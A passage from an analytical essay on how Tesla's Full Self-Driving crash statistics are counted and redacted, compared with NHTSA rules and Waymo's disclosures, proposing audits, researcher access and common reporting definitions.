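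Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If one of the six crashes in the example happened ten seconds after the driver took over, Tesla would count only five, and the claimed ratio would rise from five to six. A 30-second limit will include some crashes that the system had nothing to do with, so neither limit is perfect, but anyone comparing two companies needs to know that both used the same one. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla.

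As with the Dutch figures, a large share of motorway driving and drivers' freedom to choose when to use the system also make FSD look safer. The published ratio is therefore poor evidence that FSD is safe, although none of this shows that FSD is dangerous.

Tesla's newer European figures separate motorways from other roads, which is an improvement. Reuters reported in September that cars using FSD had 12 collisions in five countries between April and August, compared with 627 for manually driven vehicles. Those counts can't show whether FSD or manual driving is safer without the distances driven in each mode.

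### What American records leave out

Tesla has NHTSA black out details that the company considers confidential business information in the public copies of its crash reports. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes two crashes in October 2025 in which a Tesla had stopped on a motorway and another vehicle hit it from behind. The records confirm that driver assistance was on shortly before both crashes, but omit the description of events, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area. A reader can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. The car may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the driver may have fallen ill or asleep.

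In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported further cases and raised the same concern about redacted records. The missing software version is especially damaging because the system changes with every update. Without it, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether several similar crashes followed one bad release or were spread over two years.

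In a June letter to NHTSA, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal called Tesla the only company that regularly redacts such details. Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month* reports that Tesla redacted the description in 99.9% of 3,763 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. The percentage needs confirmation from a better source, but if the contrast is even roughly right, it weakens Tesla's case, because those companies also have competitors. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether confidentiality claims are valid, so the agency appears able to reject them.

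Companies can largely choose what else to publish about safety. Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety concerns, lack of transparency* (2026) quotes Todd Spencer, who heads an association of independent truck drivers, as saying that voluntary reporting leaves the public unable to judge how safe driverless vehicles are. The complaint is fair, though his members have jobs to protect. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would create national rules for driverless vehicles. Representative Kevin Mullin objected that it added no meaningful data requirements beyond the crash reports NHTSA already collects.

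Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require companies to report much more, including distance driven, number of vehicles, type of road, operating conditions and the method behind any safety claim they make publicly. They also want companies to report incidents without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA has described its reporting order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. This explains why the present data are so hard to use for comparison, but they should still be improved.

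Waymo's published mileage and crash counts show how much a company can disclose and still compete. It also submits its methods to peer review and acknowledges shortcomings in its data, so outsiders can recalculate its results and argue about the benchmark. But its figures pool all software versions, and readers could not have found the school bus regression from them. Waymo also publishes voluntarily and could stop if its results, which are now good, got worse.

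### Options short of full disclosure

The easiest improvement would be for RDW to publish a summary listing, for each situation, the version tested, the number of tests and failures, and the failure limit it had set beforehand. An entry might read "roundabouts: 120 tests, 2 failures, at most 3 allowed". This would reveal nothing about the network's design and would let critics argue about whether 3 was too many, although readers would still have to trust that RDW had counted correctly.

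Researchers with access to the underlying data could check the counting. Dudley Curtis of ETSC proposed in June that Tesla give its data to a university for verification. A qualified researcher would soon notice a mismatch like the one between airbag and towed crashes. The regulator should choose the researchers, and Tesla should be able to remove trade secrets from their report but not block its conclusions. Such a study could take months, and cars might have a newer version by then. The researchers could instead check the method once and publish the calculation, so that the regulator could repeat it for each release.

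An independent auditor could work faster and return after every major update. But auditors usually depend on the company for payment, and if one reported only "passed", the public would have to trust it just as it must trust RDW. The audit report would have to state what the auditor examined, what it found and what it could not check.

Common definitions would require the least access to confidential material. Every company could count the same types of crash, use the same time limit for counting crashes after a takeover, and report distance by software version and type of road. Mullin is right to insist that only distance on public roads should count. A company with 10 crashes in 10 million km on public roads has one crash per million km, but adding 10 million km on an empty test track would halve that rate. Companies may object that mileage reveals how fast their business is growing. But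 Tesla already advertises its total distance when that helps its case, so it would struggle to argue that the same number, broken down by software version and type of road, must stay secret.
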